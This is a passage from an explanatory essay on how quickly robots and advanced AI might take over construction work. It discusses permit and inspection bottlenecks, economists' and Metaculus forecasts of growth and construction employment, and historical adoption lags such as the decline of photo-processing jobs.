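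Permits and inspections are harder to replace, because extra robot labor can't substitute for a required approval. An inspector who visits ten houses a day could not keep up if robots finished forty a day. Cities could hire more inspectors or accept the robots' own test records, but each city would have to make that decision separately.

Faster wiring also does little to shorten construction when other work is causing the delay. Taylor and Levitt found that the average American house took about four months to build in 1971 and about seven in 2001. If robots cut ten days from the electrical work and no other trade moved faster, the house would be finished at most ten days sooner. One 2002 estimate put a builder's saving at $291 a day, so ten days would be worth about $2,900.

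People who expect explosive growth reasonably reply that advanced AI would not stop at 70 per cent of tasks. It could also draw up the permit application, plan the other trades' work and check the result, so the share of tasks that only people can do might shrink towards zero. The law and people's preferences would then limit how quickly robots spread, and both can change, though rarely in a year or two.

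### What economists and forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public what would follow in a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

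In that scenario, economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5 per cent a year, which would double the economy in 20 years. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Across the expert groups, respondents attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The median forecast without any assumption about AI was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, a little above official projections. Economists cited adoption lags, infrastructure bottlenecks and the slow spread of earlier technologies as reasons for caution.

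Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation and social norms could delay the use of capable AI, so the forecasts allow for obstacles such as licensing. Respondents disagreed mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how fast AI would improve. The researchers Karger and colleagues review disagree just as widely. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can broadly replace human labour, while Acemoglu expects near-term AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

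The survey is the best evidence of what economists think, but it is not strong evidence that they are right, because nobody has experienced an economy with robots like these. Forecasters have also been too cautious about AI's abilities, but how fast contractors buy machines is a separate question, and history is a much better guide to it.

Forecasts of construction employment show even less change. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions about American jobs. On December 5, 2026, its median forecast was that the number of construction workers would be 2.5 per cent above its 2025 level in 2030 and 0.7 per cent below it in 2035. Forecasters expected larger falls by 2035 for software developers (10.4 per cent) and for labourers and movers (6.5 per cent).

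Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that construction employment would fall by more than 16.3 per cent by 2035, and the same chance that it would rise by more than 11.6 per cent. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with robots doing half of the hours by then, because the total amount of construction would have to grow by about two thirds to keep employment from falling further. Forecasters therefore seem to think that robots are quite unlikely to do most construction work by 2035. These figures cover all construction workers, not just electricians.

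One forecaster, Patrick Molgaard, uses photo processing to show how slowly jobs can disappear even after technology makes them obsolete. Metaculus reports that the number of photographic process workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half. Most of their customers had already switched to digital cameras, and the change did not require anyone to revise building codes, buy robots or get permits.
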